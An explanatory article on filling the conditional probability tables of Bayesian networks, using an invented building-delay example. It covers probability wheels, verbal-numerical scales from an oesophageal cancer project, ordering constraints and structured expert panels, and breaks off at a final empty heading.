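# Filling the conditional probability tables of Bayesian networks from expert judgement and scarce data

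## What is a conditional probability table, and why is it hard to fill?

A Bayesian network is a model of several uncertain variables. It consists of a graph, in which arrows join the variables, and a table of probabilities for each variable. Together, the graph and tables define the probability of every combination of values the variables can take. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave these models their standard form in the late 1980s, and older papers often call them belief networks. They are now used in clinical decision support, environmental risk assessment, engineering and cyber security, among other fields. *bnRep* (Leonelli, 2024) collects 214 published networks, most from papers that appeared in 2020 or later.

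Each arrow runs from a parent variable to a child variable, and the arrows cannot form a loop. The child's probabilities depend on the states of its parents, and a conditional probability table, or CPT, records this dependence. The table has one row for each combination of parent states, and each row lists the probability of every state of the child given that combination. Because the child must be in exactly one of its states, every row sums to 1. A variable without parents has a table with a single row.

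### An invented building project

In an invented example, a firm wants to forecast whether a building project will finish late. The child variable is "project finishes late", yes or no, and it has three yes/no parents: a permit delay (probability 0.3), an inexperienced contractor (0.2) and severe weather (0.1). No arrows run between the parents, and none of them has parents of its own, so the model treats them as independent. Learning of a permit delay, for instance, does not change the probability of severe weather. Three parents with two states each have eight combinations, so the child's table has eight rows.

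| Row | Permit delay | Inexperienced contractor | Severe weather | How often the combination arises | Late | On time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | 0.504 | p1 | 1 − p1 |
| 2 | no | no | yes | 0.056 | p2 | 1 − p2 |
| 3 | no | yes | no | 0.126 | p3 | 1 − p3 |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | 0.014 | p4 | 1 − p4 |
| 5 | yes | no | no | 0.216 | p5 | 1 − p5 |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | 0.024 | p6 | 1 − p6 |
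| 7 | yes | yes | no | 0.054 | p7 | 1 − p7 |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | 0.006 | p8 | 1 − p8 |

The CPT consists of the last two columns. The firm has to find eight numbers, p1 to p8, because the probability of finishing on time is one minus the probability of finishing late. The frequency column is not part of the CPT and is calculated from the parents' own tables. For example, row 5 occurs with probability 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.216.

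Suppose p5 is 0.4. Then a project with a permit delay, an experienced contractor and no severe weather has a 40% chance of finishing late. The row is silent on how common such projects are. To get the probability that a project both has those features and finishes late, the firm multiplies the entries from all four tables: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.0864, or just under 9%. Heckerman (1996), in *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks*, gives the general rule. The probability of any complete combination of values is the product, over all the variables, of each variable's probability given its parents:

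P(x1, …, xn) = P(x1 | parents of x1) × … × P(xn | parents of xn)

The full list of these products is the joint distribution, from which the firm can calculate any probability involving the variables. The forecast is a sum of eight products, 0.504 × p1 + 0.056 × p2 and so on down to 0.006 × p8. If a project has finished late, the firm can also work backwards to the probability that it had a permit delay, by dividing the part of that sum that comes from rows 5 to 8 by the whole sum. Both calculations use every row of the table.

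Bayesian networks need fewer probabilities in large part because they leave out arrows between variables. In Heckerman's example, a network for detecting credit-card fraud, a recent petrol purchase depends on whether there is fraud but not on the cardholder's age or sex, so its table needs only two rows. A joint distribution over ten yes/no variables has 1,023 free numbers if nothing is known about its structure, but a network over the same variables needs at most 80 if none has more than three parents.

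### How fast the tables grow

The saving disappears quickly when a child has many parents or when variables have many states. Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support*, state the size formula in two forms. If the child has r states and its parents have q1, q2, …, qk states, then

entries in the table = r × q1 × q2 × … × qk

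free numbers = (r − 1) × q1 × q2 × … × qk

The number of free entries is smaller than the total by one per row, because the probabilities in a row must sum to 1. The building project has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 entries, of which 8 are free. If the firm graded the delay and each parent on three levels (say minor, moderate and serious), the table would have 81 entries, 54 of them free. A fourth parent with three states would take it to 243 entries, 162 of them free. Each extra parent multiplies the size of the table by that parent's number of states, so the table grows exponentially with the number of parents.

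The *Bayesian Network Repository*, which accompanies the statistical software bnlearn, lists the sizes of several dozen standard networks. ALARM, with 37 variables, has 509 parameters, and HAILFINDER, with 56, has 2,656. The number of variables is a poor guide to the work of filling in a network. ANDES has 223 variables and 1,157 parameters, while MILDEW has only 35 variables but 540,150 parameters. A workshop report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), names two limits on scaling these models up: filling in the parameters and the amount of computation the models require.

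### Why the records rarely suffice

The obvious way to fill a row is to count the past cases that match it. For row 5, the firm would look up its projects with a permit delay, an experienced contractor and no severe weather, and take the share that finished late. In an archive of 100 comparable projects, it could expect about 50 cases for row 1 and 22 for row 5. Three of the eight rows would have fewer than three expected cases each. Row 8 would have only 0.6, which means a chance of about 55% that the archive has no such project. Cases are this scarce even though the table has only eight free numbers and 100 finished buildings is a respectable archive.

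Even a large data set can be unsuitable. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, point out that a usable data set must record the child and all its parents together, under definitions that match the model's. A firm may know which projects ran late and which contractors it hired, but have no record of whether those contractors were inexperienced as the model defines it. Records can also be out of date, or biased in what they include. If the archive holds only completed buildings, it omits projects that went so badly the client abandoned them, and every estimate of lateness comes out too low. Drury and colleagues name volcanology, maritime accident prevention and cyber security among the fields where suitable data are often unavailable.

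Some fields have more data. Drury and colleagues take their worked example from a network of cardiovascular risk whose developers started with almost a million health assessments of Spanish workers, far more than most modellers have. After cleaning, 205,087 records remained, and the developers reported no clear shortage of data.

Published results seldom have the right form for filling a conditional probability table. Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis*, describe the typical medical case, in which papers often report how frequently a symptom occurs in people with a disease but don't always report how frequently it occurs in people without it. The table needs a row for each. Both the literature and hospital databases usually omit intermediate stages of a disease that nobody can observe directly.

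The building project has the same trouble in a different form. Suppose researchers found that 55% of projects with a permit delay finish late. The finding is relevant, yet it fills no row, because it averages over contractors and weather. In the terms of the table it amounts to

0.72 × p5 + 0.08 × p6 + 0.18 × p7 + 0.02 × p8 = 0.55

which is one equation with four unknowns. Even the weights carry over only if the researchers' projects had the same mix of contractors and weather as the firm's.

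*How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 1999) describes a case in which these obstacles combined. The team worked with the Netherlands Cancer Institute to build a network for choosing treatments for cancer of the oesophagus. The part of the model that described the tumour and its spread had 40 variables and needed about a thousand probabilities, but the hospital treated only about a hundred such patients a year. The team found too few historical patient records for reliable estimates, so it set them aside for testing the finished model. A thorough literature search produced hardly any usable figures, so the team had to rely on the knowledge of two oncologists.

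Sometimes there is no record because the event has never happened. A firm building under a new permit law, for example, has no earlier projects under that law to count. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) makes the same point about the misuse of new AI capabilities, where the stakes are higher, and calls expert elicitation crucial there. Elicitation means using structured questions to turn a person's judgement into probabilities.

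### What makes a judged probability good

A person's opinion can go in the table beside measured frequencies because, in Heckerman's account, a probability can express one person's degree of belief in an event, and such a belief needs no repeated trials. A sugar cube thrown onto a wet surface changes shape a little with each throw, so nobody can repeat the same trial many times, but anyone can still give a probability for the next throw. Two standards matter most for telling a good degree of belief from a bad one, and they are easy to confuse.

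A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) explains that a coherent person never regards a combination of bets as fair if it is certain to lose. Suppose a manager gives a project a probability of 0.4 of finishing late and 0.7 of finishing on time. The manager should then think it fair to pay 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the project is late, and 70 cents for one worth a dollar if it is on time. The two tickets together cost $1.10 and return exactly one dollar, so the manager loses 10 cents whether or not the project is late.

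Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a probability of 30%, about 30% of them occur, and the same holds for every other probability.

Suppose the manager corrects the probabilities in row 5 to 0.4 for finishing late and 0.6 for finishing on time. They are now coherent, because no set of bets can exploit them, but they can still be badly calibrated. If the manager applies them to 100 projects that all belong to row 5 and 70 finish late, the difference from the expected 40 is far too large to be due to chance.

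Coherence is easy to achieve in a Bayesian network. As long as every row consists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1, the product rule turns the tables into a proper joint distribution, so a network whose rows are filled with random numbers can be as coherent as one filled carefully. Calibration is harder to achieve and still not enough by itself. Dawid notes that a forecaster who quoted the long-run frequency of rain every day would be well calibrated, though such forecasts would never distinguish a wet day from a dry one.

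An expert's confidence also doesn't show that their probabilities are well calibrated. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. Experienced weather forecasters come close, but Dawid thought good calibration was rare in general, so this certainty is often misplaced. Calibration can only be checked against outcomes, and Renooij (2001) warns in *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks* that nobody can observe the outcomes of many events in a network. The building firm would need about a thousand projects to see six that belong to row 8, so it is least able to check the expert's answers for the rows where it most needs them.

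### Where the numbers come from

Modellers in different fields have combined expert judgement and data in different proportions. Drury and colleagues cite a review of 69 environmental risk networks, of which 18 took their probabilities from experts alone and 41 combined expert judgement with data. In a review of 44 networks for ecosystem services, 13 used experts alone, 23 used both, and only 8 used data alone. Reliance on data is much more common in medicine, where patient records are routine. *A Comprehensive Scoping Review of Bayesian Networks in Healthcare* (2020) found that the vast majority of papers learned the probabilities purely from data, while 5% used knowledge alone and 11% used both. These counts describe what modellers did and don't show whether the data were adequate.

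The numbers in a table can come from experts, who state them directly or with an aid such as the probability wheel, a disk with two adjustable coloured sectors. They can also come from records, by counting cases or by regression, which fits a single equation to all the rows at once. Or the modeller can use both, correcting the experts' numbers with the records.

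## How does a probability wheel turn a judgement into a number?

To estimate the probability that a project in row 5 finishes late, the firm can use a probability wheel, which only requires the expert to judge which of two events is more likely. Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978), in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, report that most people have difficulty giving a probability directly as a number, and that even among those who prefer to give numbers, many later have little confidence in their first answers.

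The wheel is a disk divided into a blue sector and an orange sector, with a fixed pointer at the centre. The interviewer can make the orange sector larger or smaller. If orange covers 30% of the disk, the pointer has a 30% chance of ending up in orange when someone spins the disk.

The standard account of the wheel comes from the Decision Analysis Group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a California research organisation that advised companies and government agencies. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein (1975) published the group's interview method in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*, and the 1978 manual describes it in full. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky served as consultants. The sectors are blue and red in the 1975 paper, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, but the choice of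 colours doesn't matter.

### One row, step by step

Before using the wheel, the interviewer has to settle what the question means. Staël von Holstein and Matheson use a "clairvoyant test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking for clarification. "Will the project finish late?" fails because the clairvoyant would need to know which deadline counts and what counts as finished. "Will the client receive the building more than 30 days after the contract date?" passes because it specifies both.

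The interviewer then describes row 5, which is a project with a permit delay, an experienced contractor and no severe weather. The expert takes these conditions as given and says which is more likely, the project finishing late or the pointer landing in the orange sector. After each answer, the interviewer changes the size of the sector and asks again.

| Orange sector | More likely, in the expert's view | Conclusion about p5 |
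|---|---|---|
| 10% | finishing late | above 0.10 |
| 85% | orange | below 0.85 |
| 30% | finishing late | above 0.30 |
| 50% | orange | below 0.50 |
| 40% | neither | 0.40 |

The interviewer starts with a sector that is much too small, then tries one that is much too large. Both choices are easy, which puts the expert at ease with the procedure. The interviewer can usually find the point where the expert can no longer choose with a few more questions. The manual gives a worked example about whether the unit cost of a new machine will stay below $4,500. The interviewer sets the orange sector at 10%, 85%, 25% and finally 20%, where the expert is indifferent.

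The firm can now enter 0.4 for finishing late and 0.6 for finishing on time. The expert could see the 0.6 throughout, as the blue sector. Staël von Holstein and Matheson consider this one of the wheel's main advantages, because it reminds people that raising an event's probability lowers the probability of its opposite.

The result still needs checking. The manual includes a sample interview, closely modelled on a real one, about the sales of a new product. The subject is indifferent at 45% orange when betting on sales above 1,000 units, but the interviewer wrongly records a 45% chance of sales *below* 1,000. When the same bet comes up later in the session, the subject is indifferent at 65%. An indifference point can evidently move as the expert thinks harder about the question, so important rows are worth revisiting.

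Rows are also harder to judge than simple forecasts because the expert has to imagine a particular situation for each one. In an appendix to Staël von Holstein and Matheson's manual, Kahneman and Tversky warn that people tend to treat such a condition only as a cause and overlook that it is also evidence. A permit delay holds up the work, but it may also mean that the plans were incomplete, which would cause more trouble later. An expert who thinks only of the weeks lost waiting for the permit will put p5 too low. Kahneman and Tversky advise the interviewer to have the expert first speculate about how the condition could have come about.

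### Why indifference reveals a probability

The expert can imagine choosing between two bets, one that pays $100 if the project finishes late and one that pays $100 if the pointer lands in orange. Since the prize is the same, the only reason to prefer one bet is that it seems more likely to pay. When the expert has no preference, the two events must seem equally likely, so the orange sector's share of the wheel gives the expert's probability that the project finishes late.

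It doesn't matter whether the expert is cautious or enjoys a gamble. Let p be the expert's probability that the project finishes late, q the share of the disk that is orange, and u(win) and u(lose) the value the expert places on getting the prize and on getting nothing. Indifference means that

p × u(win) + (1 − p) × u(lose) = q × u(win) + (1 − q) × u(lose)

which rearranges to

(p − q) × (u(win) − u(lose)) = 0

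As long as the expert would rather win than lose, p must equal q. Attitudes to risk affect how much more the expert values winning, but that difference cancels out.

It does not cancel out if the expert has to choose between a gamble and a sure sum of money. Renooij describes a version in which the gamble pays $10,000 if the event happens and $1 if it doesn't, and the interviewer varies the sure sum x until the expert is indifferent. The interviewer then works out p from

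x = 10,000 × p + 1 × (1 − p)

This formula assumes that the expert values a gamble at its average payout, so the expert's attitude to risk can distort the result. Under that assumption, an expert who thinks a late finish has a probability of 0.4 should be indifferent at about $4,000. But a cautious expert with the same belief might accept $2,500, and the formula would return 0.25. An expert with the same belief who likes gambling might hold out for $5,500, which gives 0.55.

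Renooij cites studies in which comparing a lottery with a sure thing gave consistently lower values than comparing it with another lottery. But those studies measured how much people valued outcomes, and she knew of no similar comparison for probabilities.

Even when the prizes are equal, an expert may dislike betting on some events. The subject of the sample interview, who works in marketing and wants the new product to go ahead, says he doesn't like betting on low sales. The interviewer asks him to imagine that he has been promoted to another part of the company and is only watching. A manager whose bonus depends on finishing on time might be similarly reluctant to bet on a late finish. In medicine, the bets can be offensive. Renooij gives the example of winning a two-week holiday if a patient dies. Asking which event is more likely, without offering prizes, avoids the offence, but an expert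 who wants a project approved can still give a biased answer.

### Rows with three states

The wheel has two colours, so a child with three states needs several rounds of comparisons. Suppose the firm wants to distinguish short delays from long ones. For row 5, the interviewer goes through the procedure once for each state and gets 0.6 for on time, 0.3 for a short delay and 0.2 for a long delay. These add up to 1.1, so at least one of them must change. The interviewer could have filled the row with two rounds and found the last number by subtraction, but that would have hidden the inconsistency.

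If a row sums to 1.1, it is better to show the expert the discrepancy and go back to the wheel than to divide each number by 1.1. Dividing would lower the probability of finishing on time to about 0.55, even though the expert has already put the probability of any delay at 0.4, which implies 0.6 for finishing on time. That earlier answer suggests that the error is in the probabilities of a short and a long delay, which add up to 0.5. If the expert revises them to 0.25 and 0.15, the row sums to 1 and agrees with the earlier answer.

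Renooij recommends checking the sums during the session, while the expert is there to correct them. Staël von Holstein and Matheson add an odds check, in which the interviewer asks how many times more likely one state is than another. The revised numbers imply that a short delay is about 1.7 times as likely as a long one. An answer of "about twice" is reasonably consistent with this, but an expert who answers "five times" needs to think again.

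### Small probabilities

Staël von Holstein and Matheson recommend the wheel for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, because people have trouble telling very thin sectors apart. A probability of 1% takes up less than four degrees of the disk. Fischhoff (1985) found in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* that people judged the sectors of single spinners fairly well but overestimated the smallest ones. The building firm could run into this problem in row 1, where nothing has gone wrong and a late finish may be rare.

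For smaller probabilities, the interviewer can replace the wheel with another chance event, such as ten heads in a row with a fair coin, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Poker hands suit people who play, but the interviewer has to get the odds right. Both SRI texts give a royal flush a probability of roughly 1 in 65,000, which is the chance of any straight flush in five cards. The chance of a royal flush is about 1 in 650,000, so if an expert judged an event as likely as a royal flush, the SRI figure would make its probability ten times too high.

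The manual also suggests a chart of 1,000 by 1,000 squares, which anyone can make from graph paper. The expert imagines that a random process picks one of the million squares. One square stands for a probability of one in a million, and 200 squares stand for 0.0002. Fractions help when experts give small probabilities directly, because most people find it easier to distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000 than 0.01 from 0.001.

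In the SRI group's experience, breaking a rare event into steps usually works better. Suppose the firm wants the probability that its contractor goes bankrupt during a project. The expert might give a probability of 0.1 that a major client fails to pay the contractor, 0.3 that the bank then refuses more credit, and 0.2 that no other company then steps in. Each number is within the wheel's range, and their product is 0.006. In a Bayesian network, the steps can become variables with their own tables, and the software multiplies the probabilities. The product covers only one route to bankruptcy, so the answer will be too low if the expert leaves out other important routes.

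### Is the wheel better than a typed number?

Renooij points out that experts may recognise the comparisons as a disguised way of asking how much of the disk is coloured, and the wheel could then lose its power to reduce bias. Staël von Holstein and Matheson saw little problem with this and let the interviewer switch to direct questions if a subject says "make the orange sector 65%". They note that the wheel still has the advantage of showing both the event and its opposite. However, they based their preference for the wheel on consulting experience, not on a controlled comparison.

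Controlled comparisons of elicitation methods are difficult because nobody can directly observe an expert's beliefs to see which method recovers the right number. Wang, Dash and Druzdzel (2001), in *A Method for Evaluating Elicitation Schemes for Probabilities*, avoided this problem by creating experts whose entire experience they had recorded. They had 28 graduate students on a decision analysis course spend 30 minutes playing a computer game in which a cat tries to catch a mouse along a row of twelve cells. The player clicks one of two buttons, "move" or "go", and the cat steps left or right. The probability of each direction depends on the button, the colour of the mouse, which side the mouse is on, and which of four states the cat is in.

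The game was a Bayesian network whose probabilities the researchers had assigned at random. The table for the cat's direction had 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 rows, and each row needed one free number. The computer logged everything that happened, typically 400 to 800 records per student, or about 12 to 25 per row on average. Each student then filled in the table by typing numbers, setting proportions on a probability wheel, and setting them on a scaled probability bar, which shows a probability as a length beside a scale. The order of the methods varied between students. Students earned extra credit for high game scores and accurate estimates.

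Wang and colleagues compared each student's answers with the frequencies that student had seen, not with the probabilities built into the game, so a student who saw an unusual run of events was not penalised for reporting it. They measured error as the average squared difference between the answers and the observed frequencies.

The bar was more accurate than typing (p = 0.03) and faster (p = 0.007). The wheel was marginally more accurate than typing (p = 0.07) but no faster (p = 0.37). The difference in accuracy between the bar and the wheel was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). All of these tests were one-tailed, so they counted only differences in the expected direction. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values for accuracy over typing to 0.06 for the bar and 0.14 for the wheel, neither of which is significant at the usual 0.05 level.

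The experiment also tested only part of the SRI method. The students set the proportions themselves, and Wang and colleagues do not mention an interviewer or a series of comparisons. Their result therefore applies to the wheel as a way of drawing a probability. Staël von Holstein and Matheson thought an interviewer was essential for avoiding serious bias, and advised against using a computer program alone unless the person had already been through several interviews about similar quantities.

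Half an hour of play doesn't make anyone an expert, but Wang and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to, because they compare each student's answers only with what that student had observed. They accept that real expertise might change how people answer, but assume that it would affect all the methods equally. That assumption is plausible for the step from a remembered frequency to a written number, and the game is a fair test of that step.

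Much of the building expert's task is different, because the expert has to draw on years of scattered cases, decide which are relevant, and reason about combinations that have never come up. The game can't test that last skill. If a student never saw a combination, the scoring method set the correct answer at fifty-fifty, so it would have marked down even a sensible guess based on similar combinations. The experiment gives some reason to prefer a graphical aid to typing, but little evidence of how accurate an expert's answers will be for rows like row 8.

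*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) tested two ways of using the wheel for continuous quantities, such as the number of days by which a project overruns. The interviewer can fix the orange sector at, say, 25% and vary the number of days until the expert is indifferent, or fix the number of days and vary the sector. Fixing the number of days gave slightly but consistently better results on several measures, including accuracy. It was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it. Staël von Holstein and Matheson had already recommended it because the expert then has to think about only one event at a time.

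In a conditional probability table the states are already fixed, so the interviewer is always looking for a probability. The finding matters more earlier, when the firm is still deciding where a short delay ends and a long one begins. The experiment suggests that the firm would do slightly better to choose a boundary that makes practical sense and ask for the probability of exceeding it than to ask for the overrun that has a 25% chance of being exceeded and use that as the boundary.

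### The cost in time

The wheel's most serious limitation for Bayesian networks is that it is slow. Staël von Holstein and Matheson report that an interview about a single quantity typically takes 30 to 90 minutes. Much of that time is preparation, and the questions with the wheel may take only five or ten minutes if the interviewer needs just a few points. At five minutes per probability, the eight rows of the building project would take 40 minutes, but the thousand or so probabilities in the oesophageal cancer network would take more than 80 hours. Renooij advises against sessions of more than an hour because the work tires the expert, and she considers the wheel impractical for networks of that size. A quicker option is to have the expert mark each probability on a printed scale with both words and numbers.

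## How do experts supply hundreds of probabilities?

The probability wheel is too slow for a network as large as the one for oesophageal cancer. Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2002) report in *Probabilities for a probabilistic network* that the whole network has more than 4,000 conditional probabilities. The part that determines the stage of the tumour needed exactly 900, which they had earlier rounded to a thousand. Each of its 267 rows must sum to one, so one number per row can be found by subtraction, which leaves 633 to assess with the wheel. At five minutes each, these would take about 53 one-hour sessions, or two years at the project's rate of one session every two weeks.

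### The oesophageal cancer project

The team spent more than a year, on and off, trying standard methods with its two oncologists, who had little or no experience expressing their knowledge as probabilities.

One method used a horizontal line labelled 0, 50 and 100, on which the physicians marked all the probabilities in a row. They said the line gave them very little to go by, and they tended to space their marks to look neat. The team had also written the questions in mathematical notation, and the physicians kept confusing the event with the condition.

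The physicians next tried frequency questions, in which they had to imagine 100 patients with a certain shape and length of tumour and say how many could swallow only liquids. Psychologists have recommended such questions because people need little effort to register how often things happen. But the hospital had so few cases that the physicians found it almost impossible to picture 100 patients with the same rare combination of features.

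Gambles worked no better. The physicians found many of the lotteries hard to imagine, because the situations were rare or it seemed unethical to bet on them, and each answer took a long time. Van der Gaag and colleagues thought that more training would have prevented some of these problems, but that assessing thousands of probabilities would still have taken too long.

They therefore designed a faster method around a vertical line with both words and numbers beside it.

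| Words | Number |
|---|---|
| (almost) certain | 100 |
| probable | 85 |
| expected | 75 |
| fifty-fifty | 50 |
| uncertain | 25 |
| improbable | 15 |
| (almost) impossible | 0 |

Four studies support the scale. In the first, people listed the expressions they commonly used for probabilities, and the team kept the seven most frequent. In the second, other people ranked these seven and largely agreed on the order. In the third, participants judged how close each pair was in meaning, and the team used these judgements to place the expressions on the line. In the fourth, people made the same decisions whether they received probabilities as words or as numbers. The words are translations from Dutch, and "uncertain" at 25% may surprise an English speaker, so a team working in another language would do well to repeat the studies.

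Each question appeared in ordinary words next to its own copy of the scale. For row 5 of the building project, a question could read: "Consider a project with a permit delay, an experienced contractor and no severe weather. How likely is it that the client receives the building more than 30 days after the contract date?" The team kept the questions for one row together, on sheets that the physicians could spread out on a table. The physicians started with the state that was easiest to judge and divided the remaining probability among the others. This spared them from imagining a new patient for every number and let them check that the row summed to 1.

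Five interviews of about two hours each, over roughly two months, produced all 900 probabilities. The team reports a rate of 150 to 175 an hour, or one every 20 to 25 seconds. Nine hundred in ten hours is 90 an hour, so the reported rate presumably leaves out explanations and interruptions. The team also spent about ten hours preparing each interview and two to five hours processing the answers, a total of 60 to 75 hours for all five.

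The physicians could give many of the numbers with little thought. They gave 412 zeros and ones, including 144 for the cancer's stage, which is determined by definition from its parent variables. Another 241 numbers came from what the team called trends. After filling in one row, the physicians might say that patients in another row were "10% worse off", and the team took this to mean that 10% of the patients in each state would move to the next worse state.

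The same rule would work for the building project. Suppose row 5 has probabilities of 0.60 for on time, 0.25 for a short delay and 0.15 for a long one, and the expert says that severe weather makes things 10% worse. Row 6 is then

on time: 0.60 − 0.06 = 0.54

short delay: 0.25 − 0.025 + 0.06 = 0.285

long delay: 0.15 + 0.025 = 0.175

The scale was only one reason the physicians worked quickly. By this time they had practised with probabilities for a year, and the team had told them that rough answers would do, because a sensitivity analysis would later show which numbers to refine. In a later study with general practitioners, Witteman and Renooij found no difference between the probabilities people gave on verbal, numerical and combined scales. The least experienced doctors preferred words and the most experienced preferred numbers. A combined scale therefore seems to make the task more comfortable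 without changing the answers much.

Having both words and numbers on the scale also helped to prevent misunderstandings. Oncologists avoid telling patients that something is impossible and say "improbable" instead, so the two physicians took "improbable" to mean 5% or less. The scale showed 15 near that word, so they could see the mismatch and place their mark lower.

### How good were the physicians' numbers?

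Van der Gaag and colleagues suspected that the printed numbers had attracted the physicians' marks. Excluding answers of 0 and 1, 20% of the probabilities the physicians gave directly fell exactly on one of the other five printed numbers. This is weak evidence, because most of the answers were rounded to the nearest 5%, as the researchers had noted in 1999. Five of the 19 multiples of 5 between 0 and 100 are on the scale, so answers spread evenly over the multiples would fall on a printed number about 26% of the time. The numbers 15 and 85 were among the ten most common answers, which is more suggestive because they are not especially natural round numbers.

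The team also compared the answers with the records of 156 patients from 1978 to 1985. The records were sufficient to estimate 368 of the 900 probabilities, and the physicians' number fell within the 95% confidence interval for 250 of those, or 68%. If all their numbers had been right, close to 95% should have fallen within the intervals, which were wide, at 0.25 on average. The test was too strict in one respect, because the formula gives an interval of zero width when a frequency in the records is 0% or 100%. An answer of 2% therefore counted as a miss if there were only a handful of relevant records and none included the symptom.

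A network can still give useful answers when some of its probabilities are inaccurate. In the first test, in 1999, the stage the network rated most probable matched the recorded stage for 94 of 155 patients (61%). In a later test, they matched for only 80 of 156 (51%). There are six stages, and always choosing the most common one would have been right for 28% of these patients.

Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues report in *Evaluation of a Probabilistic Model for Staging of Oesophageal Carcinoma* that, of the 42 patients recorded as stage IVA, the network put 23 in stage III and only 6 in stage IVA. Much of the disagreement arose because the records often stated that the cancer had spread to certain lymph nodes without saying which test had shown it, and the network could only take test results as input. The physicians also found that the recorded stage was wrong for ten patients.

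After the team corrected the records and entered the missing facts, the network matched 134 of the 156 patients, or 86%. It now matched 38 of the 39 stage IVA patients, which accounts for 32 of the 54 additional matches. Van der Gaag and colleagues warn that 86% is probably slightly too high, because they entered the added facts as certain when real tests make errors. In the 2002 version they added three variables for the missing tests, and the network matched 132 patients, or 85%.

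Neither account of the improvement mentions any change to the probabilities the physicians had already given, so the rise from 51% to 85% is evidence that rough numbers can support good diagnoses once the graph and the inputs are right. A test on new patients would be stronger evidence, because the team used the same records to find the faults and to measure the improvement.

### Stating orderings and bounds instead of numbers

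An expert who cannot give a probability for row 5 may still be sure that a permit delay makes a late finish more likely. Druzdzel and van der Gaag (1995), in *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks*, devised a method that treats the probability of every complete combination of values as an unknown and turns each such statement into an equation or inequality that the unknowns must satisfy.

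The building project has four yes/no variables and so 16 unknowns. Let a1 be the probability that a project belongs to row 1 and finishes late, and b1 the probability that it belongs to row 1 and finishes on time. Let a5 and b5 be the same for row 5. Then p1 = a1 / (a1 + b1) and p5 = a5 / (a5 + b5). Suppose the expert says that, with an experienced contractor and no severe weather, a late finish is at least as likely with a permit delay as without one, and that its probability with the delay is at most one half. The two statements become

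p5 ≥ p1, or a5 × b1 − a1 × b5 ≥ 0

p5 ≤ 0.5, or a5 − b5 ≤ 0

These inequalities allow both p1 and p5 to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5. To find out which values are more plausible, a computer draws joint distributions uniformly at random and keeps those that satisfy both inequalities, about one in eight. Among these, p5 averages 0.33 and p1 averages 0.17, so the ordering gives different estimates for two rows with identical bounds.

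Published findings can go into the same system. The finding that 55% of projects with a permit delay finish late did not fill a row by itself, but the method can use it as an equation. Even if every project in rows 6 to 8 finished late, those rows would contribute only 0.28 of the 0.55. Row 5 must therefore contribute at least 0.27, and since it has a weight of 0.72, p5 must be at least 0.375. Together with the expert's upper bound, this puts p5 between 0.375 and 0.5, provided the researchers' projects resemble the firm's.

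If no distribution satisfies all the statements, either an expert has been inconsistent or several experts disagree. Druzdzel and van der Gaag suggest showing the experts the conflict and revising the least reliable statement first. They expect an ordering of probabilities to be more reliable than a number.

The averages need more caution than the bounds. The expert never said that p5 was about 0.33, and that figure depends on treating all joint distributions as equally likely. When the expert's statements barely constrain a row, this assumption largely determines the average. In Druzdzel and van der Gaag's example, a four-variable network about HIV infection, one of the probabilities could still lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

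Computation is also difficult because each additional yes/no variable doubles the number of unknowns. Druzdzel and van der Gaag therefore split the network into small groups of variables, keeping each variable with its parents. They built a prototype to illustrate the method but did not test whether it gives more accurate tables than asking experts for numbers.

The method at least lets the experts choose which comparisons to make. Renooij describes another method in which experts must compare every pair of events, which would mean 4,950 comparisons for 100 probabilities.

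### Panels of experts

The two oncologists discussed each question and marked a single agreed answer, so the finished tables don't show where they disagreed. According to Renooij, experts who seek a consensus can learn from each other, but one may dominate or the others may feel pressure to conform. Combining separate answers avoids these problems but loses the benefits of discussion. The research Renooij cites suggests that about three experts is the best number.

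Structured expert judgement sets rules in advance for how experts give their estimates. *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Blomaard, Nane and Hanea, 2025) describes three widely used protocols. In one of them, the Delphi method, experts answer separately over several rounds. Between rounds, they see information from the rest of the group and can revise their answers. The final answers all count equally. Bayesian Intelligence (2016), an Australian company, used an online version of Delphi to build a network for assessing the threat of tuberculosis to Australia.

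The Classical Model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, gives more weight to experts who do better on calibration questions. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, but the experts do not. The building firm could ask how many days late certain projects in another city finished. For each question, an expert typically gives a best estimate and a range that should contain the true value with 90% probability. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about 18 of the true values.

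The model scores each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so a score near zero suggests poor calibration. Informativeness is higher for narrower ranges, and the model includes it because an expert could capture the true values just by giving very wide ranges. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but an expert whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off gets no weight.

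The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate") combines group discussion with individual estimates. Barons, Mascaro and Hanea (2021) describe the steps in *Balancing the Elicitation Burden and the Richness of Expert Input*. The experts first study the questions and privately give a best estimate with a lower and an upper bound. They then see everyone's answers without names and discuss them with a facilitator, who encourages them to compare evidence and clear up different readings of the question. Afterwards each expert gives a second private estimate, which does not have to agree with the others, and the analyst combines these estimates with equal or performance-based weights.

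### Averaging the experts' rows

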